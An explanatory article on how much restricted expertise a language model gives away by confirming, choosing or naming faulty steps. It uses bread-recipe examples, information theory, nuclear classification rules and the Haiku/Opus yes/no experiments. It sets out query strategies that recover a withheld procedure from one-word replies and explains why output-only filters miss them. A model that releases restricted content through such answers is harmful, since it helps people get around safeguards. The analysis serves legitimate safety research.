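# Yes-or-No Checks, Choices and "Which Step Is Wrong" Questions: How Much Hazardous Expertise a Language Model Releases by Confirming or Denying

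## What confirm-or-deny questions are

A confirm-or-deny question asks a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) only to judge, or choose among, content that the asker provides. The asker supplies a fact, a plan or a procedure, and the model says whether it is right, picks one of several versions, or names the faulty step. These short answers matter for safety because developers train their models to decline some technical requests, especially those that could help someone make a weapon. A model that declines to write out a procedure may still tell someone whether the procedure they already have is correct. It is not obvious how much of the withheld knowledge gets out this way.

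### Three ways to ask about a loaf

Take a baker who half remembers a recipe for white bread. She writes down what she can:

1. Mix 500 g flour, 350 g water, 10 g salt and 7 g dried yeast.
2. Knead for ten minutes.
3. Leave the dough to rise for ten minutes.
4. Shape the loaf and let it rise again.
5. Bake at 230°C for 35 minutes.

Step 3 is wrong. Ten minutes is far too short for a first rise, and about ninety would do.

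If she shows a model the whole recipe and asks "is this right?", the correct answer is "no". She learns that something is wrong, but not what. She would have learned much more from a "yes", which would have confirmed all five steps at once.

She could instead offer four rising times (ten minutes, ninety minutes, twelve hours, two days) and ask which is best. The answer "ninety minutes" gives her the number she was missing, even though she had listed it herself. This works only if the right time is among her four.

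Or she could ask which step is wrong. A wrong-step question, strictly speaking, asks only where the error is, so the answer "Step 3" leaves her to work out the correction. If the model adds that the dough needs ninety minutes, it has supplied content of its own, and the exchange has become ordinary question answering. Chat models often volunteer such corrections, so an experimenter or developer usually has to restrict them to naming the step.

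In all three cases the baker is the asker, the model is the answerer, and each recipe or rising time she proposes is a candidate. Both parties can be machines. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt a problem and then ask a stronger one yes/no questions about its attempt. Their sample question, "Is my approach to step 3 correct?", is one the baker could have asked. Each reply carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. They also suggest, as an extension, that the small model could write several complete answers and the stronger one could pick the best. This is like the baker's second question, but with whole recipes instead of rising times.

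### Judging an answer and producing one

The baker's questions require verification, which is judging an answer someone else has proposed, whereas "How do I make bread?" requires generation, which is producing an answer. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) illustrates the difference with "What is the capital of France?", which tests generation, and "Is Paris the capital of France?", which tests verification. Language models are often better at verification than at generation, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Because of this gap, a model may be able to check a procedure even if its developer has shown that it cannot write one.

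A model asked to verify an answer can reject a correct one or accept a wrong one. How often it accepts wrong answers depends heavily on which ones people offer. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". Similarly, any model should object to a bread recipe that bakes the loaf for 35 hours. A recipe that bakes it for 35 minutes in an oven thirty degrees too cool is harder to fault, and it is also closer to the mistake a real baker would make.

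### Why a one-word answer looks harmless

Restricted expertise is technical knowledge that a developer has decided its model should not provide to the general public. The model is supposed to refuse requests for it, but much of this knowledge also has peaceful uses. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes a grey zone of requests whose harm depends on who is asking and why, which the wording of the request does not reveal. A system that looks only at content will therefore both over-refuse, turning away legitimate researchers, and under-refuse, helping people it should have turned away.

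Confirm-or-deny queries make this worse because the technical content sits entirely in the question. A reviewer who sees only the model's output might read "No", "The second one" or "Step 3", and those words are the same whether the question concerned bread or something dangerous. In Wybitul's proposal, the system sorts each model output into a content category and then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. A bare "No" can't be categorized without the question it answers.

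A filter can catch such exchanges if it reads the user's question as well as the model's answer, because the question contains the technical content. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes filters on the company's Claude Opus 4 models that monitor both inputs and outputs in real time. The developer still has to decide whether the model has released anything by agreeing, since any dangerous sentences in the exchange are the user's own.

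### The "no comment" rule

The US government addressed that question for people before it arose for software. Restricted Data is the legal category for information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Some of it has leaked into books, newspapers and websites. Under the current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a leak does not automatically declassify the information, and a person with access who finds it in the open literature "must not confirm or expand upon" its classification status or technical accuracy. The stated reason is that a comment can do greater damage to national security "by confirming its location, classified nature, or technical accuracy". The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012)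 likewise requires personnel to take care not to make any statement that confirms the accuracy of classified information in the public media.

So the rule applies to words that anyone can already read, and what it protects is the expert's opinion of them.

The regulation mentions confirming but not denying. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) fills this gap by defining a comment as any activity that would let an unauthorised person locate the classified information, or confirm its classified nature or technical accuracy. In training slides on the bulletin, the Department of Energy (2014) told staff that accuracy "includes the fact that something will or will not work". Most of its examples of forbidden remarks are negative, such as saying that a published design "was a joke". An expert who dismisses a bad design saves the reader from spending more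 time on it.

The slides also cover something close to the baker's second question. An employee may collect and share articles on a general subject, and may email a colleague a link with the note "FYI". But a collection made up only of documents that contain classified information counts as a comment, and so does a link with a note to look at paragraph 3. In both cases, the employee reveals information by what they select, without writing a technical word.

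Refusing to answer can also reveal information. In the slides, a spokesperson answers "no" when someone asks whether there are nuclear weapons in country x, "no" for country y, and "no comment" for country z. The third reply effectively confirms that there are weapons in country z. The department's remedy is for staff to give the same kind of non-answer to every question in a classified subject area, including those they could safely answer. A language model that judged every bread recipe except the correct one would similarly reveal which one was correct.

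The precedent shows that an institution with a lot to lose treats confirmation as a disclosure in its own right, but the department offers no measurement of how large that disclosure is. Language models also differ from weapons officials. An official's confirmation is valuable because everybody knows that the official has seen the real documents, whereas a language model has mostly read what the public can read, so its confirmation is worth only as much as its accuracy. The rule also protects the fact that something is classified, which has no close counterpart in a chatbot. It bars comment only to people without authorisation, so a cleared colleague with a need to know may hear the answer, which is roughly the arrangement Wybitul wants for verified users of AI systems.

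### Two intuitions

Many people's first reaction is that a short answer gives away very little, because anyone who can write down a nearly correct procedure must already know most of it, and anyone who can't will have nothing worth checking. The baker supplied the ingredients, the order of the steps and the oven temperature, and the model added one word. Rinberg and colleagues give an example of someone with nothing worth checking. They argue that if a small model can't work out the first five decimal places of √17, no sequence of yes/no questions will help it. This is too strong mathematically, since an asker could close in on any number by repeatedly asking whether it lies above or below some value. Their point holds better when the asker doesn't know what kind of thing is missing. A baker who has never heard of yeast won't think to ask about it, and a model that can only confirm or deny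 can't bring it up.

Refusing to check people's work also does harm. Most people who want a check are students, technicians and researchers with ordinary reasons, and it often helps them avoid an accident.

The opposite intuition starts from the observation that candidates are cheap. Our baker could find fifty bread recipes in a minute, many of them contradicting one another and a few of them bad. What she lacks is a way to tell which to trust. Anthropic makes this argument about biology when it describes the internet as "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information" and notes that a website can't help in real time when a person gets stuck. On this view verification is the scarce good, and a model that only ever said "yes", "no" or "step 3" would be supplying the part of expertise that amateurs find hardest to get anywhere else. (Anthropic is describing a full assistant, one that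 also explains and analyses data, so its argument lends this view only partial support.)

The second intuition gets stronger as other ways of checking get harder. Bread is easy to check, because the baker can bake the loaf and know by evening whether the recipe works. If a trial took three months, used up materials that were hard to replace, or could injure her, even a short answer would be very valuable if it saved her one failed attempt.

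These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first measures what the model adds to the text and the second measures what changes for the person. A one-word reply can add little to the text and still change a lot for the person. Which view is the better guide in a given case depends on three quantities.

### What would decide between them

One factor is the asker's starting knowledge, which determines how good the candidates are, whether the right one is among them, and whether the asker can correct the mistake after hearing "step 3". An experienced baker will see the problem at once, but a beginner may change the kneading instead, or lengthen the rise to only fifteen minutes and ask again.

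The answerer's accuracy matters just as much, and a single percentage can mislead. If 90% of the candidates people submit are wrong, a model that always says "no" will be right 90% of the time without giving them any useful information. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score this strategy would earn, and report acceptance of correct candidates separately from rejection of wrong ones. On the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, since superseded, produced the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

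Those two rates show how accuracy and starting knowledge interact. Suppose a model judged bread recipes exactly that well, and a beginner brought it a hundred recipes, of which ten were right. It would answer "yes" to eight of the right ones and about eleven of the ninety wrong ones, so a "yes" would be correct about 42% of the time. If a better baker brought a hundred recipes, of which fifty were right, the same model would answer "yes" to forty right ones and six wrong ones, so a "yes" would be correct 87% of the time, about twice as often as for the beginner. The multiple-choice tests that developers use to gauge hazardous knowledge measure the model's accuracy but not the asker's starting knowledge.

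The remaining quantity is what the asker can do with a correct answer. Even a full answer doesn't guarantee success. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to just over 17%, which still left them wrong more than four times in five. Laboratory work also requires what Anthropic calls tacit knowledge: skills that are hard to put into words, such as reading the visual cues that show when a reaction is ready, and parts of a protocol that nobody wrote down. A baker's equivalent is the feel of properly kneaded dough, which no answer about step 2 will give her. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week, in-person study of how much models help at the bench. It randomly assigned novices to work with the internet alone or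 with the internet and several companies' leading models. Novices in the second group could ask the models anything, so the study measures the effect of full assistance. Some of that effect presumably comes from checking, but the design does not separate it out.

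## How much information a short answer can carry

Information theory can measure how much a one-word reply gives away. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured a message by how many messages the sender could have chosen from. Picking one of M equally likely possibilities takes log₂ M bits, the number of times you have to halve M to get down to one. A yes/no answer picks one of two, so it carries at most one bit on average. When the baker asks which of four rising times is best, the answer carries two bits.

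Possibilities are seldom equally likely, so Shannon also defined entropy, the average number of bits needed to remove a given uncertainty:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the probability of one possibility. If the baker gives each of the four rising times a 25% chance, her entropy is 2 bits. If she gives ninety minutes 70% and the others 10% each, it is about 1.36 bits, and if she is certain, it is zero. The formula also applies to the reply. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer carries less than a bit when the asker can partly predict it. If "yes" is 80% likely beforehand, the reply carries 0.72 bit.

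Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, explain entropy through the parlour game. One player picks an object at random, with probabilities both players know, and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. If the entropy is H bits, no strategy can average fewer than H questions, and the best one averages less than H + 1. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) proves that the best average stays within those limits even if the game must end, as real games do, with a "yes" to a specific guess. Both results assume that the player may ask any yes/no question. Someone checking a procedure may be able to ask only certain kinds, and this restriction makes a large difference.

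### Finding one recipe among 65,536

Suppose the baker knows that her recipe has eight steps. Each step has four options, which she considers equally likely, and exactly one is right. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 possible recipes, or 2¹⁶, so she needs 16 bits of information to identify the right one. The model always answers questions about the recipe correctly.

If the model will only judge whole recipes, she has to try the recipes on the list one at a time. *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (Burin and Shayevitz, 2017) gives the average number of guesses for N equally likely candidates as (N + 1)/2, which here is about 32,768. Nearly every reply is "no", and each early "no" rules out one of about 65,000 recipes, which provides roughly 0.00002 bit. A "yes" to the first guess would provide all 16 bits, but it is so unlikely that the first reply carries less than 0.0003 bit on average.

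She does much better with yes/no questions that halve her options, such as "Is the right option for step 1 one of these two?" Each reply then gives her one full bit, so two questions identify the right option for a step and 16 identify the whole recipe. If she can ask the model to pick the best of four options for each step, she needs only 8 replies of two bits each.

With the wrong-step question, she submits a complete recipe, and the model names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. If the answer is "step 3", she knows that steps 1 and 2 are right, so she keeps them and tries another option for step 3. At each step, she is equally likely to try zero, one, two or three wrong options before finding the right one, an average of 1.5. Over eight steps, she gets an average of 12 wrong-step replies plus a final "no errors", or 13 replies in total. In the worst case, she tries three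 wrong options at every step and needs 25 replies.

So a model that never states a correct step can still release the whole recipe, on average in fewer replies than the halving questions take. It needs fewer because "step 3" is one of nine possible replies and can carry more than one bit (here about 1.2 on average). If the model listed every wrong step instead of only the first, she could test all eight steps at once and would finish within four replies. A rule that lets a model point out errors but not correct them withholds little from someone who can list the options.

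### Why equal bits save unequal amounts of search

The baker gets the same 16 bits whichever way she asks. The number of replies differs because a reply carries the most information on average when it splits the remaining possibilities evenly, and "is it exactly this recipe?" separates only one recipe from all the others.

Bits can also differ in how much later work they save. Burin and Shayevitz study an asker who may put yes/no questions to an oracle (an idealised answerer) before testing candidates one at a time. They show that one truthful answer to a well-chosen question roughly halves the expected number of tests, and that k answers divide it by about 2ᵏ. Suppose our baker gets some halving answers from the model and must then bake the remaining candidates. Ten answers reduce the expected number of loaves from 32,768 to about 32. Each answer carries exactly one bit, but the first saves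 her 16,384 loaves on average and the sixteenth saves half a loaf.

Entropy doesn't determine how many guesses a search takes, either. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, shows that someone who asks "is it this one?" until the answer is "yes" needs at least 2ᴴ/4 + 1 guesses on average when the entropy H is 2 bits or more. He also shows that the average can be as large as you like even when the entropy is close to zero. Guessing the result of a coin toss, which has 1 bit of entropy, takes 1.5 guesses on average. A baker who is 99% sure of one recipe and spreads the last 1% evenly over 65,535 others has only 0.24 bit of entropy, but she needs about 329 guesses on average because the search is very long when her first guess is wrong.

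Average leakage has a similar problem. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that the usual measure, mutual information, is an average number of bits, which suits a channel that people use many times but not an adversary who receives only one or a few outputs. A model that gives away the entire recipe one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing leaks two bits on average, and so does a model that always gives away only the rising time. The baker's chance of a correct loaf at the first attempt is about 12.5% with the first model and 1 in 16,384 with the second. Another measure, min-entropy leakage, avoids this problem by measuring how much the output improves the chance of guessing the secret correctly.

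### What the asker already knows

Few people who want a procedure checked are guessing at random among four options at every step. Suppose a better baker is 90% sure of each step and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the other three options. Her entropy is about 0.63 bit per step, or 5 bits for the recipe, so she already has about 11 of the original 16 bits.

Her replies also go further. The chance that her favourite recipe is entirely right is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so when she asks "is this right?" the two answers are almost equally likely and the reply carries 0.99 bit. The beginner got less than 0.0003 bit from the same question. Here is the average number of replies each of them needs:

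| What the model will do | Beginner, all options equally likely | Better baker, 90% sure of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whole recipes | about 32,768 | about 90 |
| Answer yes or no about one step | 16 | 9.3 |
| Name the first wrong step | 13 | 2.6 |
| Pick the best of four options for a step | 8 | 8 |

Rare long searches inflate the figure of 90. If she tries recipes in order of likelihood, she finds the right one within 25 attempts about four times in five. She needs 9.3 yes/no questions to collect 5 bits because she has to ask at least one about every step, including those she already has right. Dagan and colleagues prove that such piece-by-piece questioning never has to average more than H + r questions for an object with r parts, or 13 here.

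As intuition suggests, a knowledgeable asker receives fewer bits, but she may need only two or three short replies to get them, and those bits complete the procedure. This assumes that she is right about 90% of the steps she feels 90% sure of. If she is confidently wrong about several steps, she will start her search in the wrong place.

### When some answers are wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the model never makes a mistake. Shannon calculated how much information is lost to errors in a telegraph-like channel that sends 1,000 equally likely binary digits a second, of which 1 in 100 arrives wrong. The channel carries 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. In Shannon's extreme case, the received digits have nothing to do with the ones sent, so no information arrives even though half the digits are still right by chance.

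By the same reasoning, a yes/no answer that is wrong with probability p carries 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. This assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely and that both kinds of error are equally common.

- Wrong 10% of the time: 0.53 bit.
- Wrong 20% of the time: 0.28 bit.
- Wrong half the time: nothing.

A model that was wrong every time would be worth a full bit again, since the baker could simply reverse its answers.

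At 0.53 bit per reply she needs at least 30 replies, on average, to gather her 16 bits, and at 0.28 bit she needs about 58. These are lower limits, and simple methods do worse. If the model errs 10% of the time and she asks each of her 16 halving questions once, all 16 answers will be right only 19% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 63% but takes 48 questions. Asking each five times raises it to 87% and takes 80 questions.

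Repetition helps only if the errors are independent, and I would not expect that of a language model.

A model that has learned the wrong rising time will probably give the same wrong answer each time, so asking again will only make the baker more confident in it. Real error rates also differ between right and wrong candidates. At the rates that Davidson and colleagues measured on basketball scores, a reply carries 0.37 bit if half the candidates are right, and 0.15 bit if only a tenth are. Error rates for models checking laboratory procedures would have to be measured separately.

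An unreliable answer may also fail to change what the asker does. Burin and Shayevitz give the extreme case of a guesser who is almost certain of one candidate and gets a very noisy answer about it. Suppose the baker is 95% sure her recipe is right, asks whether it is, and gets a "no" from a model that errs 10% of the time. She should still be about 68% sure, so her recipe remains the best one to try first.

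### From yes and no to a whole solution

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a general version of the baker's halving method. It applies to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be much harder to find. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation of the generation-verification gap, which is that generating an answer means searching a vast space and judging one does not. Each problem in NP has a search form ("find a solution") and a decision form ("does a solution exist?"). A search-to-decision reduction is a fast method for solving the search form using an oracle that answers only the decision form.

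The standard example is satisfiability, in which the task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions. The asker proceeds like this:

1. Ask whether any solution exists.
2. If so, set the first variable to true and ask whether a solution still exists.
3. If the answer is "yes", keep that setting. If it is "no", the variable must be false.
4. Do the same for the next variable, until none are left.

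With 100 variables, this takes 101 questions, although there are about 10³⁰ possible settings. The method works because fixing a variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (2022) notes that satisfiability and several related problems have this property, and that this simple observation led to a family of search-to-decision reductions.

The oracle's question is equivalent to "Can a correct recipe begin with these three steps?", which lets the beginner settle one step at a time. It is easy to confuse with the ordinary check, "Is this complete recipe right?", which left her with 32,768 attempts. For someone starting with little knowledge, then, a model that judges fragments reveals far more per reply than one that judges only finished procedures.

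The method doesn't work for every problem. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) cites a proof by Bellare and Goldwasser that some problem in NP has no search-to-decision reduction unless two much larger complexity classes, EE and NEE, are equal. The oracle also has to be reliable, because one wrong "yes" early on can commit the asker to a beginning that no correct solution shares. According to *Average-Case Complexity*, the reduction applies only to decision methods that succeed on most instances.

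Two other failures matter more for people with procedures to check. The first is that the asker may not have thought of the right option. If ninety minutes isn't on the baker's list of four rising times, the halving questions will rule out the first two, then the third, and she will wrongly conclude that the fourth is right. A final check of the whole recipe would show her that something was wrong, but not where. With wrong-step questions, she would hear "step 3" for all four times and know that her list was incomplete, but she would still have to find the missing option herself.

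The other failure is that the parts may be impossible to judge separately. The right rising time depends on how much yeast is in the dough and how warm the kitchen is, so "is ninety minutes right?" may have no answer on its own. The baker lacks 16 bits however the steps are grouped, but she needs more replies when more steps have to be judged together. If the eight steps form four pairs and the model can judge each pair only as a whole, each pair has 16 combinations and she needs about 34 replies on average. If the steps form two groups of four, she needs 257, and if all eight have to be judged together, she is back to 32,768.

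### Measuring what leaks

Entropy counts all uncertainty alike, but a developer mainly cares whether someone has become surer of a restricted answer. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure for this called impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the asker's belief in the correct restricted answer before and after the exchange. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Suppose the baker's recipe were restricted, and her belief that ninety minutes was correct rose from 0.25 to 0.9. The ratio of p_after to p_before is 3.6, its logarithm is 1.85, and multiplying by 0.9 gives about 1.66 bits. If she had become completely certain, the result would have been 2 bits.

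Multiplying the logarithm by p_after separates important changes from trivial ones. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone would score them equally. But after the second rise, the asker still thinks the answer is almost certainly wrong. The weighted scores are 2.85 bits for the first rise and 0.03 bits for the second.

Because a developer can't know in advance which reply a model will give, Glukhov and colleagues also define expected leakage, the average over all possible replies. Suppose a baker thinks ninety minutes has a 25% chance of being right, and asks a model that errs 10% of the time whether ninety minutes is right. She will hear "yes" 30% of the time, which raises her belief to 75% and leaks 1.19 bits. The rest of the time she will hear "no", which lowers her belief to about 4%, for a leakage of −0.10 bits. The expected leakage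 is therefore 0.29 bits. Unlike mutual information, this measure doesn't count an asker's growing confidence in a permissible answer, even a mistaken one.

### Limiting leakage, and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues then require a safeguard to keep expected leakage below a limit, ε, for every set of k questions and every prior belief in a specified collection. They prove that if a safeguard limits the leakage from each single reply to ε, k replies leak at most kε plus a term for dependence between the replies. That term is zero in some cases, such as when every reply follows deterministically from one true answer. The result covers an asker who spreads questions over separate conversations, where the safeguard cannot take earlier replies into account.

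Small leaks therefore add up, and a strict limit on the total leaves very little for each reply. The authors describe a safeguard that passes on the model's real answer with a fixed probability and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty message. The probability is ε, the leakage allowed per reply, divided by the leakage from the most revealing question. If that question would leak 2 bits, and the developer wants to keep 100 replies to a total of 1 bit, each reply may leak 0.01 bit and the model can answer only one question in 200. Honest users get an answer just as rarely, so the model keeps one two-hundredth of its usefulness on those questions. The system must also choose at random when to withhold an answer. If it went silent only when the true answer was sensitive, the silence would give that away, just as the spokesperson's "no comment" confirmed the weapons in country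 z.

Other safeguards might be cleverer, so the paper also proves a limit that applies to all of them. It measures usefulness as the information an honest user gains about her own question. The argument has three steps:

1. What a reply reveals about her question is at most what it reveals about the restricted question, plus what it would still reveal about hers to someone who already knew the restricted answer.
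2. What it reveals about the restricted question consists of an impermissible part, which the safeguard holds to ε, and a part about permissible answers.
3. What it would still reveal about her question can't exceed the uncertainty that would remain in her question once the restricted answer was known.

Her gain is therefore at most the sum of ε, the information about permissible answers, and that remaining uncertainty. This holds for every restricted question, so her gain can't exceed the smallest such sum.

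If the bread recipe were restricted, an honest baker who wanted only the rising time could learn little more than ε, unless the reply also concerned permissible answers. This is because anyone who knew the recipe would know the rising time, so the remaining uncertainty is zero. Someone asking how to clean a bread tin would lose nothing under this limit, because knowing the recipe wouldn't answer his question.

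Glukhov and colleagues conclude that such defences inevitably trade usefulness for safety. The proof supports this where honest and restricted questions overlap, as they would for most requests to check technical work. It doesn't establish how large the loss is in practice, and to apply the limit, a developer would need to know what askers already believe. The proof also assumes that everyone faces the same safeguard. A system that verified its users, as Wybitul proposes, could give a credentialed researcher a full answer and apply the limit to unverified users.

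### What bits leave out

None of these quantities depends on whether the fact conveyed is useful. Shannon deliberately excluded the meaning of messages, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, introducing Shannon's theory in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, adds that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

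Suppose the baker asks which of four rising times is right, and then which of four patterns the original baker cut into the crust. Each answer carries two bits, and if her belief in either rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the leakage is 1.66 bits. But the rising time determines whether the bread turns out well, while the pattern is only decoration. The value of knowing the rising time also depends on how long each trial takes. If she tried the four options in turn, she would fail 1.5 times on average. With bread, those failures take an evening or two. If each trial took three months, the same two-bit answer would save her four and a half months.

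Researchers who study information leaks can account for such differences with a gain function, which *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) describes as the benefit to an adversary of taking a particular action when the secret has a particular value. Shannon entropy is then one special case among many. If a good loaf counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, learning the rising time raises the baker's expected gain from 0.25 to 1, assuming she has everything else right, and learning the pattern adds nothing. But somebody has to supply the gains, and for a real procedure that means knowing which steps people get stuck on and what they lose when an attempt fails, which takes expertise in the field. Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by scoring the asker's finished work, as Rinberg and colleagues did when they counted how many problems a small model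 solved after ten yes/no answers.

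## Experiments in which a stronger model answers only yes or no

Sixteen yes-or-no questions can pick out one recipe among 65,536, but only if the asker chooses good questions and uses the answers properly. Rinberg and colleagues tested how well language models do both. Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models from late 2025, asked the questions, and Opus, the largest, answered them.

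The researchers were mainly interested in compression. If ten yes/no replies can turn Haiku's wrong answer into a right one, then ten bits can replace a full written solution from Opus, which typically ran to hundreds of words. The same set-up also measures how much a model reveals when it only confirms or denies.

### Ten questions about one attempt

Each trial had four steps:

1. Haiku tried to solve a problem.
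2. It wrote ten yes/no questions about its own attempt, all at once.
3. Opus answered each question with "yes" or "no".
4. Haiku read the ten answers and revised its solution.

The team used eight sets of problems that a computer can mark. The five easier sets were grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition-style algebra, geometry and number theory (three sets from the MATH collection), and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). The three harder sets were short Python programming tasks (MBPP), problems from an American mathematics competition (AIME), and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam).

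The main score, the recovery rate, is the share of problems that Haiku solved after the exchange, counting only those that Haiku first got wrong and Opus got right. Haiku recovered 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier sets and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The paper presents these figures as the share of the gap between the two models that ten bits can close.

### How much Haiku recovered without Opus

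Some of that improvement would happen without Opus, because Haiku gets a second attempt and goes back over its steps when it writes ten questions about its own work. Rinberg and colleagues therefore ran the same protocol with Haiku answering its own questions. The difference between the two versions shows what Opus's answers added.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers itself (%) | Opus answers (%) | Difference (points) |
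|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 110 | 19.1 ± 2.0 | 23.3 ± 1.1 | +4.2 |
| Algebra | 85 | 28.6 ± 1.5 | 27.5 ± 2.2 | −1.1 |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1 ± 1.8 | 37.3 ± 3.2 | +9.2 |
| Number theory | 12 | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 72.2 ± 15.7 | +5.5 |
| GPQA science | 15 | 40.0 ± 14.4 | 40.0 ± 14.4 | 0 |
| Python code | 44 | 36.4 ± 1.9 | 37.9 ± 2.8 | +1.5 |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8 ± 1.4 | 6.9 ± 1.4 | −3.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5 ± 0.6 | 7.9 ± 0.6 | +1.4 |

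Each score is the average of three runs, and the figure after each ± is the standard deviation between runs. If you weight each score by its number of problems, Haiku solved about 107 of the 557 problems by answering its own questions and about 118 with Opus's answers. Opus's answers account for roughly 11 more solved problems, or 2% of the total.

The gains on grade-school maths and geometry exceed the spread between runs, though each amounts to only about five problems. On code, the gain is less than one problem. The headline figure of 72% comes from number theory, where only 12 problems qualified and Haiku reached 67% by itself. The standard deviations understate the uncertainty because they measure only the variation between repeated runs on the same problems. With just 51 geometry problems, a different selection could easily move either score by six or seven points.

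Opus's answers did not help Haiku on GPQA or AIME. On GPQA, this is probably because Opus itself did little better than guessing, scoring 33.8% in this study where guessing would earn 25%. Weak performance by Opus probably doesn't explain the AIME result, since Opus scored 94.4% there against Haiku's 57.8%. Haiku still did slightly worse on AIME with Opus's answers than with its own.

The control does not show how many problems Haiku would have solved by simply trying again. The researchers sorted the problems by a single run of each model, and single runs can be unreliable. Without asking any questions, Haiku retried problems that all three Claude models (including the mid-sized Sonnet) had originally solved, and it failed 59% of those from AIME and 83% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. Some of its original failures were presumably accidental too. In a related run, when Haiku asked its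 own questions, it also solved 44% of the algebra problems that all three models had failed, which is hard to explain if those failures came from missing knowledge.

There is some evidence that the small advantage is real. When the team repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the asker, Opus's answers beat self-answering on all seven benchmarks tested, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 points. On the hardest mathematics, AIME, a weaker asker did not benefit. An older version of Haiku, which had scored 3.3%, recovered none of its 87 unsolved problems, whichever model answered.

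### What the answers contributed

The paper is inconsistent about what information Opus had when it replied. The main text describes giving Opus the correct final answer. An appendix describes Opus relying on its own worked solution to produce the same results, and reports a separate run in which Opus had the correct answer.

In that separate run, which included problems that Opus itself had failed, the average recovery rate across the eight benchmarks was 23.9% when Haiku answered its own questions and 26.6% when Opus answered them. In another variant, the answerer worked only from its own solution, and a judge could end the exchange after five questions. The averages were then 21.9% with Haiku answering and 22.0% with Opus, so using Opus made almost no difference. The judge often accepted an answer too early, which makes this comparison less reliable, but the variant is closer to ordinary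 use, where nobody has given the model the right answer beforehand.

The five published transcripts, all from problems that Haiku recovered, raise further doubts because the supposedly decisive "no" is false in two of them. One of the two is a shopping problem with a correct total of $16. Haiku asked whether $5 of food plus $11 of taxed goods came to a final total of $16, and Opus answered "no". Haiku still gave $16 as its final answer.

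The other is an AIME problem about counting cubic polynomials p(x) that satisfy p(m) = p(2). The constant term appears on both sides and cancels, so it can take any of its 41 permitted values, and the correct total is 18 × 41 = 738. Haiku asked whether the constant was free to vary and whether it should multiply by 41. Opus wrongly answered "no" to both, and Haiku still arrived at 738. The paper describes these replies as correcting Haiku's errors, but at most they prompted Haiku to recheck its work.

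Of the problems that Haiku first got wrong and then solved with help, 31% had received only "yes" answers. Ten confirmations could only have helped Haiku locate its error by suggesting where it wasn't. Rinberg and colleagues attribute these recoveries to the structured self-checking.

In another 37%, most answers were "yes" but one or two exposed a misunderstanding. For example, Haiku asked whether "10 times more than the fourth friend" meant adding ten times that friend's number, and Opus answered "no". In a geometry problem about folding paper, Haiku had confused the fold with another line, and two "no" answers corrected the mistake. These cases resemble the baker hearing that step 3 is wrong, since she too would need to have asked about that step.

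The method usually failed because Haiku asked poor questions. Sometimes Haiku set the problem up wrongly and then asked about each later step, and Opus correctly confirmed them all. On programming tasks, Haiku often asked about side issues, such as whether a function should reject negative inputs, and never about the actual bug.

Asking 100 questions instead of ten didn't solve this. Recovery with Opus's answers rose from 23.3% to 27.6% on grade-school maths, but it fell slightly on code and Humanity's Last Exam. It rose on three of the eight benchmarks, fell on four and stayed the same on one.

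Haiku's questions also drew out far less information than ten yes/no answers can carry. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and ten yes/no questions can identify any such number, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Haiku could have written all ten in advance by asking about each binary digit of the answer. Truthful replies from a model that knew the answers would then have revealed every one. Instead, Haiku asked about its own method and recovered 7%. The experiment measures what leaks when a model uses its questions to check its work in the usual way, not the most that ten answers can release.

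### When the stronger model writes the questions

Rinberg and colleagues tested whether poor questions were limiting Haiku's performance by having Opus both write and answer the questions, while Haiku still produced the final solution. Recovery rose from 37.9% to 51.5% on code and from 7.9% to 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. Across all eight benchmarks, Haiku recovered about 141 of 557 problems, compared with 118 when it wrote the questions itself.

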